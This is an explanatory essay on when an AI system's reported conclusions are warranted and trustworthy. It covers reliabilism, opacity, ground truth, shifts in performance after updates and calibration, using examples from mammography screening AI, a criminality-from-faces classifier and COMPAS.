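# What makes an AI system's reported conclusions warranted and trustworthy

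## What does it mean for an AI system's conclusion to be warranted?

AI systems give people many kinds of conclusions, such as diagnoses, forecasts, mathematical proofs, findings from laboratory data, and messages that a task is done. A conclusion here is any claim that a system presents as the result of its work, whether or not it gives reasons or states its confidence. Warrant, a term from epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge), is whatever entitles someone to believe or assert such a claim. Warrant comes in degrees, and a claim can be true without it.

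Many of these systems are language models, which developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running code or searching. Other systems do one narrow job, and the first example is one of these.

### Four questions about one scan

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received Europe's first authorisation for software that can report a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, as normal without a radiologist reading it. The standard of care in Europe is for two radiologists to read each scan, according to MedTech Dive. Under the authorisation, at least one radiologist must still read any scan the software does not class as normal.

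Suppose a woman receives such a report. Whether it is true depends only on whether she has breast cancer. It is warranted if she or her doctor has good enough grounds for believing it. The system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for all the scans in a programme, not just hers. Whether people in fact trust the system is a fourth question. The four answers can differ because truth and warrant are properties of a single claim, trustworthiness is a property of the system, and trust is an attitude of the people around it.

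According to Vara, around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so a system that labelled every scan "normal" would nearly always be right. But its label would provide no information about any particular woman.

Philosophers have older examples of true beliefs that are not knowledge. In *Warrant: The Sober Truth*, Alvin Plantinga describes a climber so eager to climb that he expects sunshine despite a forecast of high winds, rain, sleet and snow. The forecast turns out to be wrong and the day is beautiful, so his belief was true, but it was not knowledge. Plantinga also retells Bertrand Russell's story of a person who gets the right time by glancing at a clock that stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. The clock is the better model for an AI system because the person, unlike the climber, did not ignore any evidence. They read the clock as anyone would, and a glance could not show that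 it had stopped, though watching it for ten minutes would have. Similarly, one correct output is weak evidence that the system behind it works.

A warranted conclusion can also be false. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) scored 114,229 past mammograms from one institution with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year. They then simulated a policy of ruling out cancer in the lowest-scoring scans without a human reading them. At a strict threshold, the policy ruled out 41,127 scans, of which 49 (0.12%) came from patients diagnosed with cancer within 12 months, compared with 0.76% in the whole set. A report of "no cancer" on any one of the 41,127 would have had strong support, yet 49 of the reports would have been false. Those 49 would have rested on the same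 grounds as the 41,078 true ones, a score below the threshold. The radiologists who originally read the scans had not recalled 19 of the 49 patients either.

Trust and trustworthiness can likewise occur without each other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) defines trust as an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness as a property of the person or thing trusted. The paper's example is Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but would not have if they had known this. The opposite error occurs when prejudice leads people to doubt someone who deserves belief.

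Trust of this kind can show in behaviour, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Before Vara's software was authorised to report on scans unaided, it only tagged scans as normal, and radiologists still read them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women in the German programme and found that radiologists who saw the tags spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one the software had left unclassified. They may have trusted the tag, or scans that are easy for software to classify may also be easy for people. The study could not time the radiologists who worked without the tags, so it cannot separate these explanations. Whether the faster reading was warranted depends partly on how many cancers were among the tagged scans. Radiologists found 45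 among the 262,055 scans tagged normal.

Durán and Pozzi add that trust between people is reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. A friend who reveals a secret has betrayed someone in a way that a broken-down car has not. Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust software in this fuller sense. Whether someone is entitled to believe a scan report depends mostly on the reliance part, so "trustworthy" below means worth relying on for true conclusions.

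Users can accept correct advice from an AI system for bad reasons. Researchers often call reliance appropriate when users accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, object that this measure leaves out why the user accepted the advice. It treats a person who accepts a correct answer after examining the evidence the same as one who accepts it because the interface looks authoritative. Only the first person's acceptance is warranted, because the second is right by luck, like the person with the stopped clock.

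### Whose warrant?

So far "warranted" has applied loosely to both beliefs and reports. Three things could be warranted: the system's own judgement, the belief of the person who reads its output, and the published claim.

It is doubtful that an AI system makes judgements at all. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model distinguishes likelier continuations of a text from less likely ones, but not true claims from false ones. On that view, even asking whether the model deserves trust is a mistake, because only something that checks its claims against evidence and revises them could deserve it. Even so, a process that selects likely text could, after the right training, produce true answers far more often than false ones, and a reader might learn that it does. Karnatak and colleagues take no position on whether AI systems believe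 or know anything, and evaluate only how their outputs function for the user. That approach seems right, since people can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it has no beliefs. What follows therefore concerns readers' beliefs and published claims.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) separates the reliability of a claim from justified reliance on it, which also requires that the evidence be current and that whoever acts has the authority to act. In the paper's example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record stays in the agent's context, meaning the stored messages it works from, and is still correct about the earlier draft, but neither Oma nor the agent may rely on it for the new one. The same applies to the scan. A "normal" report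 may describe Monday's images accurately, but a woman who finds a lump on Thursday is not justified in inferring from it that she is well.

The usual problem with published claims is overreach. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, treats warrant as a licence to make some assertions and not others, depending on the evidence, and pairs each licensed claim with a stronger, unlicensed one. If a team of AI agents proposes an old drug for a new disease and the drug does well in a laboratory test, the researchers may write that the candidate has support under the reported search and test conditions, but not that the therapy works in patients. Li calls the slide from the weaker claim to the stronger one "claim drift". A mammogram report can easily drift in this way, because "normal" can mean "these images show nothing suspicious", "this woman has no breast cancer" or "she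 will not develop a cancer before her next screening", and these claims need quite different amounts of evidence.

### Where warrant comes from

Plantinga uses "warrant" to mean whatever makes a true belief knowledge when the belief has enough of it. He allows that warrant may come in degrees. His definition deliberately leaves open what warrant is, which makes it useful here because the existing accounts disagree about that. These accounts fall into three families.

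One family of theories holds that a belief's warrant depends on the process that produced it. If the process is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true results over a stated range of cases, the belief is warranted even for someone who has no idea how the process works. Computational reliabilism applies this idea to algorithms. Plantinga's related theory is more demanding. He requires that a person's faculties be working properly, in an environment that suits them, according to a design that aims at truth and is good at reaching it. He illustrates the need for that last condition with an apprentice god who builds creatures that sincerely confuse horses with hearses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* explains that he insists on proper function because a theory without it would count beliefs that are right only by accident as warranted. Plantinga was writing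 about human minds, but his condition about environment applies easily to scanners. Vara warns that even the best model's performance can shift with new hardware or a different population, and its monitoring software returns a clinic to full reading by radiologists when daily measurements leave set limits.

A second family of views ties warrant to evidence and to reasons that someone can state. A radiologist who calls a scan suspicious can point to the shadow that worries her, and a colleague can look at the same spot and disagree. This view is attractive because it makes the grounds public, so other people can find the mistake. Karnatak and colleagues include such a requirement in their account of AI, which says that users must be able to find out what supports a claim and how strongly, and to contest it. A list of citations does not meet the requirement if nobody can tell whether each source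 supports the sentence that cites it.

The remaining family of views concerns what happens when people act on a claim. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, coined the phrase "warranted assertibility" for the merit of an assertion. According to the summary in *Warranted Assertibility*, he measured that merit partly by the evidence behind the assertion and partly by how reliable its guidance is. For the mammogram, the guidance is "do nothing until the next invitation". We can judge that guidance by how the women who followed it fare.

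A person could accept all three accounts and still have to choose which to rely on, because they may have a track record but no reasons for the conclusion, or have reasons before there are any outcomes to check. With AI systems, the missing part is most often the reasons.

### Opacity

Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that matters to whether its result is justified. The same process may therefore be less opaque to an engineer than to a patient, or less opaque in ten years than it is now.

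Humphreys contrasted computation with mathematical proof. A mathematician can go through a written proof line by line, decide which steps matter, and accept the theorem on that basis. Nobody can do this for the calculations that turn a mammogram into a risk score. Humphreys thought the obstacle was practical, since a human could in principle examine each step if the computation were slowed down enough. But people use computers for their speed, so he concluded that computational science must give up this kind of transparency. One might add that someone who followed every step might still not find a reason for the score, because a complete list of multiplications does not look like a reason such as "there is a shadow here".

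Durán recounts a well-known failure that shows how opacity can hide bad reasons. Researchers found that an image classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves had been relying on the snow in the background. Such a classifier scores well on a test set where wolves stand in snow and huskies do not, but its correct answers have the same defect as the stopped clock's. Someone who could see that it relied on snow would reject that as a reason for calling an animal a wolf.

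Advocates of transparency respond by trying to recover reasons from inside the algorithm, exposing the features and functions that produced the output. Reliabilists, such as Durán, look for justification outside it. Human experts are also partly opaque, both to others and to themselves, and a radiologist who says a scan "just looks wrong" has given a weak argument. But she can answer a follow-up question, and her colleagues have a fair idea of the mistakes radiologists make.

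### Ground truth

Judging an AI system's conclusions by their track record or consequences requires something to check them against. This is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer as far as anyone can establish it. It can't always be established right away. A biopsy settles whether a lump is malignant, but no one performs biopsies on women whose scans look normal, so researchers have to wait and see which of them fall ill.

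Whether an AI system's reading of a mammogram counts as correct can depend on how long researchers wait for cancers to appear. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of software that reads mammograms, found two studies that counted only cancers detected at the screening itself and four that added those appearing in the following 12 or 24 months. Cancer prevalence was 0.64 to 0.71% by the narrower count and 0.71 to 1.22% by the wider one. Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are the main evidence that a "normal" report was wrong. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that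 could be due to chance.

A longer follow-up also lowers every reader's measured sensitivity, which is the share of cancers that the reader catches. In the data of Bernstein and colleagues, with 12 months of follow-up, radiologists had recalled 716 of the 864 patients with cancer, or 83%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's system on British scans, used 39 months of follow-up, and the first human reader caught 43.7% of the cancers while the software caught 54.1%. The countries and their recall habits also differ, so follow-up does not explain the whole gap. But cancer within 39 months is a proxy for cancer on the day of the scan, which nobody can observe directly. Some of the tumours in the longer count may have been invisible that day, or not yet there.

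A diagnosis is one of the harder conclusions to check, and the examples in later sections range from easy to hard. Mathematical proofs are at the easy end. A program can check a proof written in a formal language without waiting for anything to happen in the world, so Li credits systems whose outputs are checked this way with much stronger warrant than most. A forecast takes longer to check, but if it is well worded, there is a date on which everyone can see the result. A laboratory finding has no such date, and someone has to pay for the repeat experiment and interpret it correctly. The outcome of a diagnosis may take years to appear, and part of it stays hidden.

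Recommendations are the hardest case. If a manager asks a language model which of two candidates to hire and follows the advice, she will see how one performs but never how the other would have. There may also be no fact about which choice was correct. For such cases, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) keeps Plantinga's idea that warrant comes in degrees, but measures it by the range of reasonable circumstances in which the recommendation would still have support. Advice to hire the first candidate has little warrant if it holds only on one reading of the job description, and more if it holds under every sensible way of filling in the details.

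## Is it enough that the system is usually right?

Most people who use a translation program don't know how it works. They believe its output because such programs are usually right. Smart, James and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) that people in general take this attitude to machine learning, the methods by which software learns from examples. Whether they realise it or not, these people are following reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process.

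Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is warranted, or "justified", if it came from a reliable process. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman set it out in 1979. Smart and colleagues illustrate it with a story from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher see a bird land on a branch, and both believe, correctly, that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert is matching the bird against a large store of memories, which is a reliable process, so only she is justified. She is justified even though she couldn't describe what her brain did. The conclusions of an image classifier trained on millions of bird pictures may likewise be justified even if it can't describe how it reached them.

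Reliabilism doesn't require an expert to prove that her method works, which makes the theory attractive for opaque AI systems. But it also implies, oddly, that two doctors could have identical evidence about two diagnostic programs and only one of them would be justified in believing the output, because her program happens to be reliable and her colleague's doesn't. Reliabilists accept this, and can say that the unlucky doctor did nothing wrong but still lacked justification.

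### Durán's version for algorithms

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defines computational reliabilism as the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To achieve this, he adds, people must have designed, coded and maintained the system in line with a range of "reliability indicators". He also says that reliability is a propensity and not merely a track record. It depends on how often the system would be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that nobody has yet put to it. For example, someone who guesses five coin tosses correctly is not a reliable guesser, because they would be right only about half the time over many more tosses.

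Durán contrasts this with justification by transparency. On that view, a person is justified if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached its output, and the person has reasons to believe that it did so in that way. One tool for showing this, LIME, approximates a complicated model near a single case with a simpler one that people can read. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counted against it.

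The difference is easiest to see where both approaches apply. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team used software from the company BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help, and found baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A defender of transparency would point to the software's map of links between drugs, genes and diseases, which shows the drug blocking a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Durán looks instead at what surrounds the software, and sorts the indicators into three types.

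Technical performance covers how the developers collected and cleaned the data, which design they chose, and how well the outputs matched data from elsewhere. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses after its makers didn't test its software enough. Scientific practice covers the expertise and established knowledge that went into the system. BenevolentAI's software drew on genetics, pharmacology and models of disease. Durán imagines a rival program that reaches a similar result by data analysis alone. He says researchers should not believe its output until they have compared it with existing knowledge and run clinical trials.

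The remaining type, which he calls the "social construction of reliability", involves more than scientists agreeing that a system is reliable, as his example shows. After the team announced its result, other researchers warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's antiviral defences and so harm some patients, especially those with immune deficiencies. The debate revealed a fact about the drug that the software's output had omitted, and it narrowed the conditions under which doctors should accept that output.

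Durán admits that he has no complete answer for how to order or weigh the indicators when they conflict. This is a serious gap because users most need guidance when the indicators conflict, as they do in his own main example, where the technical performance is good but the science is poor.

### A classifier for criminal faces

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) trained four classifiers on photographs of 1,856 people to separate criminals from non-criminals. According to Durán, about 1,120 of them had no criminal convictions, and the rest were convicts or wanted suspects. The best classifier was a convolutional neural network, a kind of model common in image recognition. Durán reports that it scored 0.9540 and concludes that it classified faces correctly about 95% of the time.

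That misreads the 0.9540, which is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC measures discrimination, or how well the scores separate the two groups. Given one criminal's photograph and one non-criminal's, each picked at random, the network will score the criminal's higher about 95% of the time. Labelling a single photograph is usually harder because it also requires a cut-off. The network labelled 89.51% of photographs correctly, a figure that *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) quotes from the original paper. Labelling everyone a non-criminal would have been correct about 60% of the time.

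Wu and Zhang checked that their network had not reached 89.51% accuracy simply by memorising its examples. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the level of chance. This shows that the two sets of photographs differed in some way the network could detect, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. Suppose that most of the criminals' photographs came from one kind of camera and most of the others from another. Shuffling the labels would spread both cameras evenly across the two groups, so a network that had learned only to recognise cameras would also have fallen to about 50%. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* attributes the high accuracies in this line of research to this kind of confounding. Wu and Zhang controlled for race, gender, age and facial expression, but they could not control for differences they had not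 thought of.

Durán goes further and claims that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing from facial traits alone that someone is a criminal, however accurate their network is. He gives several reasons, some better than others.

Durán objects that Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicted well although it was wrong about how the planets move. This example seems to count against him, because an astronomer who used Ptolemy's tables to find Mars next month was justified in trusting the prediction, though not the theory behind it. Durán also calls it circular to justify an output by the functions that computed it. That objection would be fair if someone had only inspected the network's internals, but an accuracy score compares outputs with labels that came from outside the network.

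His stronger arguments are that researchers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting data and tuning settings, and that the network has no connection to any established knowledge about crime. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and it would be surprising if these could be read from a face. Both arguments give reason to doubt that the network would stay accurate on new photographs.

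Even if it did survive, most of the people the network flagged could still not be criminals. Suppose the network were right about 90% of criminals and 90% of everyone else, and a police force used it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were criminals. The network would flag 90 of the criminals, but also 990 of the other 9,900 people. Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged, or about 8%, would be criminals.

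The score therefore gives some justification for guesses about other photographs from the same two collections, but almost none for calling a stranger a criminal. Durán is right about the stranger, but "however accurate" is too strong. If such a classifier stayed accurate for new people, photographed with new cameras in other countries, it would be strange for a reliabilist to give its accuracy no weight. The indicators make most sense as evidence about whether a system will stay accurate beyond its test set. On that reading, the classifier's lack of connection to criminology matters because it makes continued success unlikely.

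### Which process?

A reliabilist has to say which process produced a belief, and there are always many candidates. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Feldman gave it a well-known statement in 1998. Suppose that a model diagnoses a patient with a rare heart disease. The diagnosis came from this model, from this model working on cardiology, and from this model working on rare heart disease. All three descriptions are true, and each process has its own error rate. The numbers might look like this:

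| Process | Patients | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model on all patients | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| The model on patients with heart disease | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |
| The model on patients with a rare heart disease | 100 | 60 | 60% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, and that figure would hardly change however the model performed on the 100 patients with rare diseases. Overall accuracy would be 94.4% if it got all of them wrong and 95.4% if it got all of them right.

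The doctor knows only that the model reported a rare disease, so she needs to know how often such reports are correct. The 60% figure is instead the share of patients with a rare disease whom the model correctly identified, which matters to a hospital worried about missed cases. Suppose the model also reported a rare heart disease in 20 patients who had a common one. Then 60 of its 80 reports of a rare disease were correct, or 75%.

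A system's accuracy can differ widely between groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for classifying gender from faces was about 99% accurate for white men but as low as 65.3% accurate for another group. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that when people and AI systems work together, a gain for the whole dataset can also hide failures in subgroups. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that a doctor may be more reliable than an AI system across the whole population but less reliable among local patients or patients with a particular disease, or the reverse. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. He concludes that doctors often can't decide what to do by following the rule "defer to whoever is more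 reliable".

Some reliabilists say that two beliefs come from the same process if the believer took the same mental steps to reach them. This doesn't help with AI, because the doctor reads every diagnosis off the screen in the same way, so common and rare diseases end up in one process again. Another proposal is to divide cases by every factor that affects accuracy, but then nothing limits how narrow the processes get. For example, multiplying numbers by adding them is an unreliable method, but it gives the right answer for two times two. If we narrow the process to "adding when both numbers are two", it becomes perfectly reliable. If we keep narrowing like this, every belief comes from a process that is always right if the belief is true and always wrong if it is false, and reliability no longer explains anything.

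Judging a system's reliability over every possible input is the opposite extreme, and it is no better. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rotated images of vehicles and found that a vision model misclassified 97% of the possible poses, including an overturned school bus that it labelled a snowplough. Probably no such model is reliable over all the images that could exist, including pure static. Yet a system that recognises upright buses almost perfectly can still give someone good reason to believe there is a bus ahead on an ordinary road.

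The most promising reply for a reliabilist is to measure reliability locally, on cases where the input resembles the one at hand and the system's answer, or the correct answer, was of the same kind. Whoever chooses these cases must not consider which ones the system got right, and the group must be reasonably large, which rules out the trick with two times two. The system's success on the group should also be no accident. For example, a vision model trained mainly on white men's faces is reliable on such faces because of that training, and its users may be justified in believing its output about white men but not about other people.

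This reply requires someone to decide which cases count as similar, and the more similar the cases must be, the fewer there are to test. If a system gets 60 out of 100 diagnoses right, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. A hospital will therefore have a less precise accuracy figure for patients like this one than for patients in general, and for the rarest diseases it may have no useful figure.

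Durán already allows that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatment. He describes it as a success in the United States, though he notes that many claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgement. This is weaker evidence of unreliability than it looks, because the program could disagree with those doctors without being wrong.

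### Can past success be enough?

Even with the right group of cases, we still have to justify inferring from past cases to the next one. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone cannot justify scientists in believing that a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) is reliable. The record of deep learning as a whole doesn't help, he says, because nobody has counted the failed attempts. A particular model's record is more informative, but it usually comes from test data that resemble the model's training data.

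Duede gives two reasons why such a record can mislead. First, developers can often train many models that do equally well on the test but behave very differently in use, a problem called underspecification. Second, the data in many fields have "fat tails", meaning that extreme cases are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. A test set may include many unusual cases and still miss most kinds of them. If one kind of case occurs once in 10,000, about nine in ten test sets of 1,000 cases will contain no example of it. Since the models are opaque, scientists can't inspect them to see which will work well in use.

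Duede argues that deep learning can't borrow its justification from instruments, computer simulations or experts, which people also rely on without fully understanding them. Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction, but careful trials could establish their limits because a consistent physical process connected the image to the object. A deep learning model is a mathematical function with no such physical link to the thing it describes. A computer simulation is also a mathematical procedure, but its designers know the principles it applies and when they hold. Trust in experts rests on reasons that somebody can examine. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because other mathematicians have checked the proof. Even if a deep learning model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can yet examine them in that way.

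Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on these models, but that philosophers have yet to explain how. He sees promise in experiments that study the model itself.

A reliabilist can reply that Duede has changed the question, because process reliabilism requires only that the process be reliable, while Duede asks what justifies believing that it is. The distinction is real, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy a program, because the hospital can't act on reliability it has no evidence of. Durán's reply is more useful. He agrees that technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, and he adds the other indicators to support the inference from past cases to new ones. His view is closer to Duede's than their labels suggest, since neither thinks a good test score is enough.

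Duede's argument is strong against a single score on a test set that the developer assembled. It is weaker against years of results from the clinic where doctors will go on using the system, because models that scored the same on the test would by then have performed differently. Even a long run of successes, though, is poor evidence about rare, serious errors. Humphreys, whose account of opacity Durán uses, points out that errors can be serious even when they are too few to affect the statistics.

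### Systems that change after the test

A system's record also comes from one version of it in one setting, and either can change. Hatherley describes several ways the setting can change. A hospital might replace its records software, so that the same information arrives in a different format. Wealthier people might move into a poor neighbourhood and bring a different mix of diseases. A celebrity might announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to come in and ask about it. In each case, a model may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, programs that had accurately predicted demand for products began to fail because people were suddenly buying far more face masks and hand gel.

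The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data, but then the old test results describe a system that no longer exists. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. This could also happen on a single day at two hospitals that update their copies separately. The newer diagnosis isn't always better, since extra training data can lower a model's accuracy. The doctor also can't see why the diagnosis changed, a problem Hatherley calls "update opacity".

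An update can make a system more accurate overall and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version diagnosed 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and the new one diagnoses 930 correctly, but both versions are right about only 850. Overall accuracy has risen by three percentage points, but 50 patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly now get a wrong diagnosis. Researchers measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which here is 850 out of 900, or 94%. The lost answers matter because users learn from experience when to rely on a system. Hatherley cites experiments in which an update disrupted these habits, and people and software together performed much worse until the users had learned the new version's weaknesses.

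A reliabilist treats an updated model as a new process that needs its own evidence. Only new tests can settle how much of the old evidence still applies, which depends on how much the model has changed. Ferrario and colleagues therefore include stability under updates in what developers should measure and report. Vara's daily monitoring of its mammogram software follows the same logic. This answers the objection in principle, but testing takes time, and a company that updates its model every few weeks may replace each version before anyone has learned much about it.

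### Decisions about people

Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable process can justify belief in a model's output without any explanation of how the model works, but they argue that some uses also need moral justification. They discuss COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners on how likely they are to commit another crime, which in practice means how likely the police are to arrest them again. Officials use the score when deciding whom to release. A prisoner can't tell the program about extenuating circumstances, and nobody can argue with it. Even good statistics on 10,000 prisoners wouldn't explain why this particular person would reoffend.

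For decisions of this kind, Smart and colleagues require that the person affected can contest the decision and that someone is accountable for it. A black box provides neither, even if it is reliable. They propose adding a "moral wrapper" rather than asking developers to open the box. The wrapper consists of human procedures through which people can challenge the model's output and hold its makers and users responsible.

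A reliabilist can accept nearly all of this. Reliabilism is a theory of when a belief is justified, and a parole board could be justified in believing that a prisoner is high-risk and still treat him unjustly by refusing to hear him. The stakes also affect how much evidence is enough. Wu and Zhang, in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, told their critics that they had intended their work only for academic discussion. That intention may affect how much harm their classifier does, but it doesn't make the classifier's labels more likely to be true. Someone who used the classifier to make arrests would need much better evidence than someone who wrote a paper about it. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* similarly concludes that, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences, everyone with a stake in such a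 system must assess whether it is trustworthy rather than assume that its results are correct.

The two kinds of justification are also less separate than this reply suggests. A prisoner who contests his score may point out that the file records someone else's conviction, or that he has since become too ill to leave his bed. If the board listens, it will avoid some false conclusions that the program alone would have produced. The hearing that the board owes him on moral grounds can therefore also make the process more reliable, as long as the board corrects more errors than it adds.

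## What does a stated confidence add?

An accuracy figure describes a whole group of cases, and a doctor with one patient often can't tell which group is relevant. A stated confidence might help because it applies to a single conclusion. A doctor should respond differently to "cancer, 95%" than to "cancer, 55%", even if both come from the same program with the same overall record. But a program can print any number next to its answer, so the number adds warrant only if it reflects how often such answers are right.

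### Calibration and the Brier score

That connection is usually called calibration. The statistician A. P. Dawid gave a strict definition in 1982, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a weather forecaster. On the days when the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, it should have rained about 30% of the time, and the same should hold for every other probability the forecaster used. In symbols, P(true | stated probability = c) = c for every c. It isn't enough for the average forecast to match the overall share of rainy days, because forecasts that are too high on some days and too low on others can cancel out.

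In real data, few claims have exactly the same stated confidence, so researchers sort claims into bins, such as 80% to 90%. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of claims that were right. The expected calibration error, called "calibration error" below, is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. It is zero when average confidence equals the share of right claims in every bin.

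The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false claim as 0. Lower scores are better. A claim stated with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false.

A forecaster can't improve their expected Brier score by misstating their confidence. Suppose a claim's real chance of being true is p and the forecaster states c. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (c − p)². Only (c − p)² depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and organisers of forecasting tournaments often use one for that reason.

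Suppose three systems each judge the same 100 yes-or-no claims, half of them true. System A gives every claim a 50% chance of being true. System B gives 90% to fifty claims, of which 45 are true, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 are true. System C sorts the claims into the same two groups as B, but gives them 100% and 0%.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the Brier score into parts:

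Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

To compute the parts, we group the claims by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that were true. Discrimination is the average squared difference between each group's share of true claims and the share in the whole set. Both averages weight groups by size. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of true claims in the whole set. It depends only on the questions, so no system can change it.

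| System | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B (90% or 10%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C (100% or 0%) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B is useful. C is miscalibrated but still far more useful than A, because anyone who has seen C's record can turn it into B by reading "100%" as "90%". Engineers routinely make this kind of adjustment. A gives the same number to true and false claims, so no adjustment can make it useful. Someone who has not seen C's record is worse off, though, since "100%" suggests there is no need to check, and ten of C's hundred verdicts are wrong.

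Brier scores are comparable only when they are calculated on the same questions. If a program gave every mammogram in Bernstein and colleagues' set a 0.76% chance of cancer, the overall rate in that set, its Brier score would be about 0.0075. That looks much better than B's 0.09, but the program would be no more informative than one that labelled every scan "normal".

Most studies of language models measure something slightly different, the model's confidence that its own answer is correct. If B had to answer "true" or "false" and state its confidence, it would state 90% every time and be right 90% of the time. That figure is useful, but it doesn't show which ten answers are wrong. In the studies below, discrimination means separating right answers from wrong ones. It is measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and B does no better than A.

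### Calibration without knowledge

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. When they gave every answer a confidence of 50%, which was the average success rate, the calibration error was 0 and the Brier score was 0.25, just like System A's. They also tried an estimator that used the exact difficulty of each question and ignored the answer. Its calibration error was 0.01, its Brier score 0.17 and its AUC 0.83. Despite these good scores, the estimator gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence, so it could not have helped a user choose between two conflicting answers.

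System A needed the right base rate, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without it. Their result holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and every past forecast decides each day whether it rains. A forecaster whose next number is predictable will fail against this opponent, who can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast of 40%, for example, would be followed by rain.

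The forecaster can overcome this problem by choosing forecasts partly at random. In one simple version of the method, the forecaster uses a fixed list of numbers, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, and tallies how often it has rained after each. It can't have rained too seldom after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%. So if no number on the list has been exactly right so far, there must be two neighbouring numbers where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. The forecaster picks between them at random, with odds based on the past errors. Because the opponent can't know which number will be picked, rain and sunshine both tend to cancel old errors as much as they add new ones. Over many days the forecasts become calibrated to within about the gap between neighbouring numbers.

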